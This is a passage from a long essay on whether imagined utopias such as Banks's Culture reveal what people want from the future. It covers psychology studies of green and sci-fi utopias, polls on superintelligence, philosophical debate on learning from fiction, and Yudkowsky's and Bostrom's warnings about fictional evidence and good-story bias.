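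The wording probably accounts for some of this. The Green text mentions people who are careful and share, while the Sci-Fi text mentions appliances. A text about the Culture could describe the same wealth but also say that people there are kind, that the machines are good company and that most of the land looks like countryside. The Sci-Fi text also leaves out superintelligence and uploading, so it tests views of robots and wealth more than of anything specific to Banks or Egan.

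### Wanting a future and working for it

In the first study in *Greens or Space Invaders*, the average desire to change the world was 5.13 out of 7 in the Green group, 5.08 in the Sci-Fi group and 4.73 among people who had described an ordinary day. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the abstract's statement that the Sci-Fi utopia was associated with low motivation to change society, even among people who liked it, is a little misleading.

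The groups differed in how liking the city related to wanting change. In the Green group, people who liked their city more had a stronger desire to improve the world and were more likely to give some of a one-dollar bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. In the Sci-Fi group, liking the city had no detectable link to either. But the Green group's result is only a correlation. Someone who loves the idea of a green city probably cared about the environment already and might have given to the Sierra Club without reading anything.

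The second study provides better evidence, because there the groups themselves differed. The table shows their average scores out of 7.

| Measure | Green | Sci-Fi | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal of the city | 5.54 | 4.25 | – |
| Belief that ordinary people can help bring it about | 5.12 | 4.43 | – |
| Intention to act for the environment in the next year | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Striving to protect the environment | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
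| Striving for a better life for oneself | 4.38 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Striving for a better economy | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |

Only the first three rows show a significant difference between the two cities. Imagining the Green city made people more willing to take actions such as signing petitions and giving money to environmental groups. People who imagined the Sci-Fi city were about as willing to do so as the ordinary-day group. This isn't surprising, since environmental activism isn't needed to get technology like household robots. The researchers accept that they might have found more motivation if they had asked about studying a technology or donating to its development.

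They think the Green city motivates people partly because it gives them something to do. Ordinary people can recycle, protest or buy different things, but can't do much to invent a new source of energy. People also tend to believe that technology will advance anyway. *More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a review of this research, describes a "folk theory of social change", the belief that societies become more competent and technologically advanced over time but less warm and moral. Someone who believes this may want the Sci-Fi city but see no need to work for it.

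A reader could love the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, without ever trying to bring it about. The technology executives who admire Banks are unusual because they have laboratories and can act on that preference.

Imagining a good future may also motivate people by giving them hope. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 413 and 440 people. Participants who pictured and described a future that had dealt with climate change felt more hopeful than those who did no such exercise, and more hopeful people had stronger intentions to act. In the second experiment, a grim future had a similar indirect effect through fear. So a story might move people to act whether its future is attractive or dreadful, provided they can see what to do next. The first experiment included only people who already believed that humans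 were at least partly responsible for climate change, which made a practical response easier to think of.

### Kindness before competence

In research published in 2013, Paul Bain and colleagues tried to find out which features of a future society lead people to support it. They asked participants to imagine society in 2050 after one change, such as legalising marijuana. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's, for example in crime, technology and what its inhabitants would be like. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' support for the change.

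Fernando and colleagues report that benevolence, meaning how caring and moral people would be, was the only feature consistently linked to support. Expecting people to be more competent or technology to be better wasn't reliably linked to wanting the change. The review mentions a similar result for vegan futures. People saw these futures as warmer, and those who did were more likely to favour policies that encourage vegan diets.

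The direction of causation in these results is uncertain. People who want marijuana to be legal for some other reason may then imagine that legalization would make everybody nicer. Even so, when people picture a future they like, they apparently emphasize kindness more than efficiency or wealth. This may help explain the appeal of the Culture, whose Minds are considerate and funny as well as powerful.

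Ordinary people think about ideal societies. In three samples from the United States and Britain, Fernando and colleagues found that agreement with statements in favour of utopian thinking averaged about 4.5 out of 7, while agreement that it was a bad idea averaged about 3 or less. After describing their own utopias, people were less satisfied with society and wanted more strongly to change it. Preliminary results from another study suggested that green and science-fictional themes were both very common in the utopias people came up with themselves, so the Sci-Fi city appeals to more than just novelists and engineers.

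People also seem to want less than the maximum. *Greens or Space Invaders* cites a 2018 study by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, who asked people in several countries how much of various good things an ideal life or society would have. On a scale from none to as much as possible, the answers clustered around 70 to 80 per cent, even for health, freedom and happiness. Appliances that meet almost every desire would provide more than this. But people may give moderate answers because they imagine that the last 20 per cent has a hidden drawback, such as losing the motivation to do anything. Unlike a rating scale, a novel can show a character who has everything and remains ambitious.

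### Karnofsky's survey of utopias

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a more direct attempt to find a future that most people would like. He looked for academic research on the subject and found mostly literary criticism. He also went to the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where several people told him they had come because it was close by, and much of the discussion was about dystopias.

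He collected descriptions of utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them online on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was a short description of a world built around freedom, where people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. Advanced technology and wealth let everyone afford whatever they want, and everyone has strong friendships and enjoys their days. He had not expected this utopia to rate highest, because most of the respondents were on the political left. A utopia he wrote that focused on government "performed horribly".

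The winning description promises happiness outright, which makes it hard to object to. But a version without that promise still came third, so freedom seems to have had some appeal of its own. The winning society is also abundant, like the Sci-Fi city. The two surveys used different people and different scales, but together they suggest that people don't object to abundance itself. They may have disliked the Sci-Fi city's robots, or the idea of a life in which something else satisfies every desire and they have nothing to decide.

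In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that single features scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or more. This is partly because each feature added to a society gives some people a new reason to object. Suppose a utopia has ten features, nine people in ten like each of them, and a person's dislikes are unrelated to one another. Only about 35 per cent of people would then like all ten.

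Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties and much of their humour from jokes at someone's expense. They sound homogeneous because a writer has to describe a particular way of life, which then seems compulsory for everyone. They sound alien because a reader's present life contains many good things that the writer didn't think to mention, so something always seems missing.

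Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, games and friendship. He accepts that each of these sounds like an improvement for most people. Yet when he pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it's all for. The more he learns about its customs, such as a taboo on thanking people, the worse it sounds to him. He considers *Star Trek* and the Culture the most successful utopias of recent times, though both depend on hostile civilisations for most of their action.

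A writer can avoid all this by promising only freedom, but then readers have little to picture. Karnofsky therefore offers a range of worlds, from a cautious one that is the present world without cancer to a radical one where everyone feels maximum pleasure all the time, which many people would consider a dystopia. In between, people have careers making art and games far more elaborate than ours. One "song" has the listener live through fifty years of someone's life, including a long marriage and a divorce, before walking into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune.

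Karnofsky's last world has a waiting room with a door to each of the others. People choose a door and also choose how they will later reconsider, for example by returning to the waiting room after ten years. Karnofsky finds this world more satisfying than any of those behind the doors. Much of its appeal, like that of San Junipero, is that nobody gets stuck. But somebody has to build and maintain the waiting room and its doors, so people who object to depending on a superintelligence might depend on one whichever door they choose.

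### Polls about superintelligence

Recent polls have asked mostly about how governments and companies should develop advanced AI, and much less about what life with it should be like. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, only 5 per cent favoured the status quo. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions may have contributed to these results, but other surveys have found similar results.

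The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Humans in the Culture have no such switch for the Minds. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between packages of policies that differed in several ways at once. They generally put safety before innovation and preferred public rules to self-regulation by companies.

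Someone who wants AI paused until it is safe might still be delighted to live among the Culture's Minds once they had been proved kind, so these polls don't show that people would dislike the Culture. Yudkowsky is far more worried about AI than most of these respondents, yet he wrote Fun Theory. Banks can simply write the Minds as trustworthy, whereas poll respondents have to consider machines made by actual companies. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 American citizens in early 2026, 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 42 per cent expected a negative one.

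Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to separating distrust from preference by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81 per cent still wanted both a human and the AI to read theirs, 14 per cent wanted only a human, and 3 per cent wanted only the AI. Many may have wanted both for the sake of accuracy, reasoning that two readers catch more mistakes than one. Others may want a person involved whatever the error rate, and they might also want people involved in running a planet.

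In *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), the Future of Life Institute invited readers of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and anyone else interested to choose among twelve scenarios for the future as a whole. Separate questions covered when AI might surpass humans, whether that would be good, whether people wanted superintelligence at all, and who should be in control, which keeps forecasts apart from wishes. The 14,866 respondents were self-selected and hardly typical of the public.

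The wording of a short scenario can also influence whether people prefer it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes "Benevolent Dictator" as a society that an AI runs under strict rules, which most people think is a good thing. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Both summaries include the inhabitants' opinion of their situation, so a respondent who prefers the dictator may only be preferring happy people to miserable ones. The Culture doesn't quite match any of the twelve scenarios. "Egalitarian Utopia" also abolishes property but has no superintelligence, and "Protector God" has an AI that hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Banks's admirers and critics could also describe the Culture as either a kindly government or a comfortable zoo.

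### Telling the explanations apart

People might respond coolly to science-fictional futures because they are attached to the present. Karnofsky thinks it reasonable to resist a very different world before going through the steps that lead to it. He points out that many modern customs would horrify someone from 300 years ago, though that person might have been comfortable with each change as it came. But attachment to the present can't be the whole explanation, because people rate the absence of hunger and violence highly and liked the Green city, and both would require enormous changes. They may be attached to particular things that they expect robots to take away, such as being useful or having other people around. Philosophers have proposed a "reversal test" for detecting a mere preference for the way things are, but none of these surveys used it.

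A dislike of sameness fits Karnofsky's results well, since the utopia of freedom did best and the one focused on government did badly. It doesn't explain why people preferred the Green city to the Sci-Fi one, because neither text offers a choice of how to live. If anything, unlimited wealth ought to leave more room for variety.

Short descriptions can't explain that preference either, because the two texts are about equally short. They might explain why none of Karnofsky's utopias reached 4, but *Walden Two* seemed worse to him as he learned more about it, so extra detail doesn't always help. Researchers could test the effect of detail by randomly assigning people to read either a summary of life on an Orbital or several chapters of Banks set on one. If the chapters made the place much more attractive to people who would never have picked up the book, the earlier lack of enthusiasm was largely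 a result of the short descriptions. If the chapters made some people keener and others more hostile, the summary had hidden a disagreement.

Opinions about the Sci-Fi city varied widely, which suggests that people differ in what they value. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) suggests the same. It compared the views of prominent people in AI with those of the American public. Many of the prominent people shared the public's concern with fairness, human rights and keeping control of AI. The billionaires among them were instead optimistic about AI making people more productive and creative and giving them more leisure. They have more to gain from AI and can expect to keep their influence for longer than most people, so their views may reflect their circumstances as much as their values.

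Asking people about the same society twice would help separate values from distrust. Respondents would first say whether they wanted to live in a society run by superintelligences, and then whether they would want to if they could be certain that the machines would stay kind and that anyone could leave. Those who changed their answer to yes would mainly have been worried about the risk. Those who still said no would be rejecting the society itself, in a form close to what Banks intended.

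## What a story can show about whether a future would be good

Over ten books, Banks in effect asked his readers whether they would live under superintelligences that were certain to stay kind. A pollster could ask much the same question in one sentence. Philosophers have long used invented cases to find out what people value, and a novel may be a longer and better version of that method.

### A very long thought experiment

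A philosophical thought experiment is usually only a few sentences long. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one. In another, by Robert Nozick, you must decide whether to plug into a machine that would give you pleasant experiences you couldn't tell from real life. People's answers test general principles, such as the idea that one should always save the greater number or that only experience matters.

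De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that science fiction and fantasy draw on the same mental abilities as philosophical thought experiments, and add detail and feeling. They compare the trolley problem with an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which enemies catch up with the fleet carrying the last survivors of humanity every 33 minutes. The leaders suspect that a liner with 1,345 passengers is giving away the fleet's position, so they have it destroyed. The pursuit stops, and 47,973 people live. The decision saves more people for each one killed than diverting the trolley does. The president then keeps a note of the ship's name on her desk, and a viewer who agrees with her decision may discover that he would think less of her if she hadn't kept the note.

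Detail also corrects people's tendency to overestimate how good or bad distant events would be. De Smedt and De Cruz cite research in which people made this mistake because they concentrated on the essentials and ignored the setting. Someone who hears that nobody will have to work in 2500 may picture only the relief. A novelist has to describe how people would spend their days, including details that most readers could work out for themselves but wouldn't. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, soldiers spend months travelling while centuries pass on Earth, and each time they come home the food prices, medicine and sexual customs are stranger. Egan similarly works out how much of their own time relatives would have to spend to visit a slow Copy.

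Schwitzgebel, who writes science fiction as well as philosophy, told John Horgan that people can barely solve simple logic puzzles in abstract form and need specific examples. He thinks a fully developed story carries a thought experiment further. He was more cautious in an interview with De Cruz, saying that emotion is especially valuable in thinking about moral questions but that philosophers sometimes need to set it aside and judge more coldly. Readers whom a story has moved to tears are badly placed to tell when they should do that.

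In *Storylistening* (2022), Sarah Dillon, who also studied what AI researchers read, and Claire Craig argue that stories create knowledge and deserve a place beside other forms of reasoning in public decisions. *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, which they wrote with a third author, distinguishes telling stories to persuade people from listening to stories to learn something. For example, a committee planning for superintelligence might take from Banks the suggestion that people with everything they need still hate to feel useless, then ask psychologists whether this is true.

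### Doubts about learning from fiction

The philosopher Gregory Currie, in *Book Symposium*, accepts that people sometimes learn from fiction, but he thinks philosophers and critics have claimed far more than they can support. He also doubts that novels make good thought experiments. According to Lamarque's *Imagining and Knowing*, a review of Currie's book of the same name, Currie's main reasons are that novels are too complicated and that style matters too much in them. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* adds that an experimenter tries to remove every variable except the one of interest, whereas a novelist adds more, so a novel should bias people more than a short thought experiment does.

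But short cases aren't neutral either. De Smedt and De Cruz describe a study in which Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers several versions of the trolley problem. Despite their training, those who first read about pushing a man in front of the trolley were more likely to judge the versions equivalent than those who first read about the switch. De Smedt and De Cruz conclude that we should include the details and see what difference they make. This is sensible, but it requires several versions of the same story, and novelists usually publish only one.

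Currie also doubts that fiction can teach people what an unfamiliar experience is like. Nobody has shown how readers' feelings when they imagine a situation relate to the feelings of people who are in it. One of his examples is prison, but a former prisoner could at least say whether a prison novel gets the experience right. Nobody has been uploaded, so nobody can check *Diaspora* in this way, and his objection is stronger for uploading than for prison.

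The experiments give him some support. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combined 70 of them, with about 11,000 participants. Reading fiction improved people's scores by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, which is very little. The improvement was statistically significant only for empathy and for understanding what others are thinking, not for knowledge or moral thinking, although the differences between these outcomes could be chance. Most of the texts were short, but when Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) assigned 104 people to read a whole book in seven days, they found that narrative fiction had no particular effect on social or moral thinking.

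These experiments measured general abilities. A reader could learn from *The Player of Games* that she would be bored in paradise and still do no better on a test of empathy. Stories might therefore help people notice their own preferences even if they provide poor moral training.

Schellekens, in *Book Symposium*, replies to Currie that people learn from a lifetime of reading, and that asking what somebody learned from *Anna Karenina* is like asking what a friend learned in 1998. Currie answers that slow effects can still be measured. Nobody can detect the harm from one cigarette, but researchers know something about the effects of smoking one to four a day. He also suggests that fiction may work more like food, which people need regularly but which doesn't keep making them healthier. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, objects that Currie underrates imagination, which scientists also need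 for their boldest discoveries. That is true, but scientists can then test what they imagined, and nobody can yet test Banks's account of life among the Minds.

### The author decides how it turns out

Two of De Smedt and De Cruz's examples show how much an author controls. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a lunar colony manages without laws. Anarchists have always had to explain who would stop violent people. In the novel, a murdered man's friends kill the murderer, and the narrator remarks that this doesn't happen often. De Smedt and De Cruz credit Heinlein with showing in detail how an anarchist society could function. But Heinlein chose to make such killings rare, and a critic of anarchism would dispute that they would be, since real feuds can last for generations.

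The other example is immortality. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that it would eventually become unbearably dull, and illustrated this with Elina Makropulos, an opera character who is tired of life after centuries of it. Carlisle Cullen, a vampire in Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight* books, is slightly older and still enjoys practising medicine. Paolo, in *Diaspora*, chooses to die. These characters aren't evidence of how immortals would feel, because their creators could have made any of them feel differently. Readers can still assess the reasons a story gives for a character's feelings. Meyer's vampires have families, hobbies and big game to hunt, and the philosopher John Fischer had already replied to Williams that a mixture of pursuits might never grow stale.

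Schwitzgebel told Five Books that he likes science fiction for its many voices and its range of imagined futures. Reading several authors makes it harder to mistake one author's choices for the way things must be. But readers seldom treat novels as rival arguments. Lamarque points out that critics see no contradiction between a novel in which hope springs eternal and another in which hopelessness prevails. Similarly, few people think the Black Mirror episode "White Christmas" refutes another episode, "San Junipero".

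Sympathy for a character can also take the place of judgement about the character's world. De Smedt and De Cruz cite an experiment in which people who had read fiction felt less need to reach a quick, definite conclusion than people who had read non-fiction. They take this as a sign of open-mindedness, since a reader can go along with Heinlein's colony for a while without having to accept or reject his politics. But absorbed readers in Green and Brock's experiments noticed fewer false notes, so the same frame of mind may make people both more open and less critical. After several hundred pages with Yatima, a reader hopes that Yatima will be happy. That hope can easily turn into approval of the polis, even though the polis might suit Yatima perfectly and be dreadful for somebody else.

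### Moral claims that readers refuse

Authors have less control over what is right and wrong in a story than over what happens in it. *Imaginative Resistance*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a very short story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Jack and Jill stop in the fast lane of a motorway to argue. Craig, stuck in traffic behind them, takes out a gun and shoots them, and the cars begin to move again. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because Jack and Jill should have argued somewhere else. Readers readily accept the traffic jam, the gun and the deaths, but most resist the claim that Craig did the right thing, a reaction philosophers call imaginative resistance. Tamar Gendler observed that in such cases readers respond with "That's what you think" and stop taking the narrator's word for what is true in the story.

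Philosophers disagree about why readers resist the claim that the shooting was right. Weatherson thinks an act can be right only because of other facts about it. This story contains no facts that would make the shooting right, so in his view readers can't make sense of the claim. Gendler thinks readers could imagine that it was right but don't want to, because they suspect the author wants them to take the same view in real life. Others think there is nothing special to explain. Kathleen Stock discusses a sentence that praises a mother for killing her baby because it was a girl. She argues that readers resist the sentence because they can't think of a context that would make it true, and that they resist less if they learn that every girl in the town faces slavery.

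Whichever explanation is correct, Banks can stipulate that the Minds run a civilisation, but not that this arrangement is good. If he had added that the mind-reading ship in *Excession* was doing nothing wrong, readers could have disagreed with him as easily as with anyone else. They judge the story by their own values, so they can learn something about those values from their reactions to it.

Stock's example also shows how an author can get round the difficulty. Banks doesn't have to insist that the Culture's interference is right, because he gave the Culture statistics that support it, and many readers draw that conclusion themselves. They may be right about a power that has such statistics, but they can't infer from this what to think of real powers that interfere without that evidence.

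A lack of resistance doesn't prove much either. Nolan argues in *Imaginative Resistance and Modal Knowledge* that philosophers have relied too heavily on resistance, which often comes from being unfamiliar with a kind of fiction. What people resist also changes over time. When David Hume described the reaction in 1757, he was complaining about the morals of older poets, whose first audiences had presumably been less troubled by them. Victorian readers likewise accepted many stories with contented servants.

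### What the story leaves open

*Look to Windward* may convince a reader that it would be good to live on an Orbital, but at most it supports the claim that this would be good if the superintelligences were kind. It can't show that they would be, because the novel's superintelligences, the Minds, are kind only because Iain M. Banks wrote them that way.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to create such machines. Let *p* be the probability that they turn out kind, *K* the value of life with them if they do, and *U* its value if they don't. The expected value of creating them is then

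*p* × *K* + (1 − *p*) × *U*.

A Culture novel may help a reader estimate *K*, and a story like "White Christmas" may help them estimate *U*, but neither is evidence about *p*.

For example, a reader might rate present life at 50, life among kind Minds at 100 and life among unkind ones at 0. Creating Minds is then worth the risk if the chance that they will be kind is above 50 per cent. He might lower the last figure to −1,000 if "White Christmas" persuades him that an unkind superintelligence could do much worse than kill him. The chance would then have to be above about 95 per cent, although the episode gave him no evidence about how likely Minds are to be kind.

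The estimate of *K* isn't entirely reliable either, because Banks also stipulates how the humans respond. He writes most of them as cheerful and decent, but they could have become listless or cruel after a few generations of having everything. Readers have some evidence about this from people they know who retired early or inherited money, though the comparison is limited because Banks's humans live for 400 years.

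### Living in the Culture, one change at a time

A reader who says "I would like to live in the Culture" may mean many different things. She can find out what she means by imagining the Culture with only one feature changed and asking whether she would still want to live there.

A reader who wants to live in the Culture could begin by checking how much of its appeal comes from the narration. Banks describes the Culture with wit and gives his drones jokes. An evening on an Orbital might sound different as a log entry: the resident attended a party, released a mild drug into her blood, enjoyed herself, asked the Hub for transport and went home. The events are the same, and the resident enjoyed them just as much. If the log entry makes the reader less keen to go, part of what attracted her was Banks's writing, which she can enjoy without living in the Culture.

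Next, the reader can imagine living in the Culture without the adventures. Many of the main characters work for Special Circumstances or get caught up in its plans, but almost nobody else in the Culture does. Even a million agents would be only one person in thirty million. A more typical life would be three or four centuries of friends, games and mountains, with no secret missions. If that sounds delightful, she likes the society, but if it sounds dull, she may have wanted to be important, which Yudkowsky thinks the Minds have made nearly impossible.

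If no ship would ever take anyone away, someone who never planned to leave would lose nothing she would have used, but she might well change her mind about going there. Perhaps she wanted the exit as insurance, in case she got bored or the Hub turned nasty. If she would still object knowing that neither would ever happen, the freedom to leave matters to her for its own sake, and no amount of comfort would fully replace it.

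The Minds' reliability is easier to put into numbers. If the Mind in charge of her Orbital had a one in a thousand chance each year of turning on the inhabitants, the risk over 350 years would be about 30 per cent. At one in 100,000 a year, it would be about a third of one per cent. The highest risk she would accept shows how much better she thinks the Culture is than her present life. Banks set the risk close to zero, so most of his admirers have never had to decide how much they would accept.

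People may also prefer Earth merely because they already live there. In *Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. They consider people who think the world would be worse if everyone became more intelligent, and ask whether these people also think it would be better if everyone became slightly less intelligent. Nearly all of them would presumably say no, so they must believe that human intelligence is at a level where any small change would make things worse. That would be quite a coincidence, and they need to explain it. If they can't, they probably just prefer what they are used to.

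The test works well on a single quantity, such as length of life. A reader who thinks 400 years would be too long can ask whether people would be better off dying at sixty than at eighty. The test also applies to the view held by the Culture's people. They believe that death gives shape to life, but this doesn't explain why the best length is about 400 years rather than 300 or 800.

There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Evolution may have made the human heart about the right size, and some changes would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test. They imagine that a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this.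 Anyone who agrees has accepted the same increase in intelligence that seemed undesirable at first.

Moving to the Culture would change almost everything at once, and Bostrom and Ord say their test is less conclusive for very large changes. A looser version is still useful. The reader can imagine that she was born on an Orbital 150 years ago and has a house by a lake, many friends and a favourite drone. A ship offers to take her to Earth for good, and she has to decide whether to go. On Earth she would have to earn a living, would sometimes be ill and would probably die within a few decades, but humans would make the important decisions.

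If she would refuse to move in either direction, much of her reluctance probably comes from attachment to home. This needn't be a bias, since leaving all one's friends is a real loss. If she would accept the trip to Earth, she cares more about human control than about health and two extra centuries of life. She should also try all these changes in a different order on another day, since order affected the philosophers' judgements about trolleys.

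### Writers who state their assumptions

Some non-fiction about ideal futures makes assumptions as generous as Banks's, but states them openly. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that superintelligence has arrived and gone well, and that people govern themselves sensibly. Bostrom then asks what would be left for anyone to do. Besides losing their jobs to machines, people would have no practical reason to exercise if a pill worked better, or to shop if a machine knew their taste. Even parents might find that a robot was better at some of their work.

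Bostrom thinks such lives could still contain pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes that people adopt for themselves or take on for one another. A reader can disagree about any of these without disputing whether the machines would be safe. Much of the book is itself fiction, including letters from a fox and scenes in which students attend lectures by a version of Bostrom, so an author can state assumptions openly and still tell stories.

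In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a "common-sense utopia" that closely resembles the Culture. A hundred billion people live in peace and abundance, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. The essay asks how this future could still be a great moral failure, even if its inhabitants were delighted with it. It might have far too few people, give conscious software too few rights, or rest on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which of these criticisms is right, but they argue that no single future is safe from all of them.

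One proposal is that the value of a future may be the product of its scores on the things that matter. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, which sounds excellent, but the product is only 0.02 because of the one terrible score. Similarly, severe depression can make a person's life go badly even when everything else is going well. But in a society, a failure that affects some people needn't spoil the lives of the others. Because the example shows how the scores are combined, someone who would average them can see exactly where they disagree. A novelist makes a similar choice about how much each flaw counts when deciding which flaws the characters notice.

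Moorhouse and MacAskill also define the value of a future in terms of gambles. If the Culture has less than half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, then an even chance of that future or extinction would be better than the certainty of the Culture. Many of Banks's readers would presumably recoil from this. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that someone could think such a gamble better and still think it wrong to take. They suspect that a future looks nearly perfect from a distance partly because people reset their expectations once they arrive. So a reader who compares the Culture with the present may be impressed, while someone born there might mainly notice what it lacks.

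MacAskill told Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make the big decisions thoughtfully while many futures remain open. This avoids relying entirely on one author's idea of a good life, but viatopia is much harder to picture than an Orbital.

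## Why novels are weak evidence about future technology

A reader who decides she would enjoy living on one of Banks's Orbitals may also start to expect that they will be built, although the novels give her no reason to. Yudkowsky describes this kind of mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). More than half the time when he tried to talk about advanced AI, people first brought up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They knew these stories were invented, but he thought the stories distorted the discussion anyway.

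### Treating a film as a precedent

Fictional evidence is an invented event that someone treats as an observation about the real world. If a doctor gives a drug to twenty patients and fifteen recover, she learns something because her wishes didn't determine the result. If fifteen of twenty robots rebel in a film, they do so because a screenwriter wanted them to. LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, which traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003, points out that writers also select their material. Even a thousand films about murderous computers are therefore mainly evidence of what audiences will pay to see.

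People can treat events in fiction as evidence even when they know the events never happened. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*. But when Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling something that had happened on another planet. He once made the same mistake. Somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, to show that connecting a brain to a computer wouldn't make a person much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç was fictional and had never had any.

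The experiments in which readers picked up false facts from stories suggest that knowing a story is fiction doesn't fully protect people from this. Yudkowsky relied instead on research into priming, the idea that glimpsing a single word can alter people's later judgements. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming results, so the experiments with stories support his claim better than the research he used.

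He also thinks a film narrows the discussion before it begins. People who start from *The Matrix* ask who would win a war between humans and machines, rather than how many kinds of mind it's possible to build or whether a superintelligence would need to fight a war at all. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which left out futures that no film had shown.

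Yudkowsky explains this problem in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. In an illustrative case, a very specific future, such as machines keeping humans in capsules, starts with odds of one to 2<sup>100</sup>. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would raise the odds to one to four, a probability of 20 per cent, and six more bits would raise the probability to about 94 per cent. Nearly all of this evidence is needed just to make the capsule future worth considering. A person who begins with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" has skipped that step, as has anyone who asks whether we will get the Culture or *The Terminator*.

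### Dull futures and clever characters

Writers leave out some futures because they would be boring to watch or read about. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the example of humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successors. This may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but films rarely show it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. If people judge what is realistic partly by what they have seen and read, they will overestimate the chance of anything that makes a good story. Bostrom calls this good-story bias and suggests giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

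Nick Bostrom suggested that fiction may lead people to overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, which he called good-story bias. He offered this as a supposition, without experimental support or a way to calculate how large the correction should be. He thought the correction might raise the estimated overall risk of human extinction. But lasting peace, like extinction, makes a poor plot. Iain M. Banks said that nearly all of the Culture's business was boringly peaceful, but he wrote about its wars and spies. Correcting for good-story bias might therefore also lead someone to consider a quiet life under superintelligence more likely than the novels make it seem.

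One boring hypothesis about uploading is that researchers simulate parts of brains to test drugs, but nobody ever raises enough money to simulate a whole brain. Another is that the first uploads are too confused to hold a conversation. Neither would have been much use to Egan, because he needed uploads who could be characters.

A novelist who writes about superintelligence also has to create a character cleverer than anyone alive. Vinge gave up on his sequel about an enhanced human for this reason. An author can make a character seem brilliant by spending a month on a reply that the character thinks of in a second, or by arranging the facts so that the character's guesses turn out to be right. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, knew who the culprit was before Sherlock Holmes examined the evidence.

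These tricks can't produce an idea that no human would have had. An author who plays chess badly can write a convincing grandmaster by copying a real game, but nobody has a record of a superintelligence running a city. The Minds in the Culture novels therefore talk like extremely quick, well-informed and amusing people. Real superintelligences might talk that way too, perhaps to put people at ease, but their plans needn't resemble anything Banks could have thought of. The novels are therefore especially unreliable for predicting what such machines would do with their power, because that depends on their plans, which Banks was least able to write.

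### The arithmetic of detail

Yudkowsky jokingly illustrates the difference between a story and a forecast by writing a scene with probabilities in it. His hero creeps onto an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus with 45 per cent. The scene quickly becomes unreadable. A novelist usually has to choose one object, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know".

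Suppose the plot of a novel about uploading depends on ten things. Scanners have to record enough detail, courts have to let companies run copies of people, enough customers have to be willing to pay, and so on. If each is 80 per cent likely and they are independent of one another, the probability that all ten happen is

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107,
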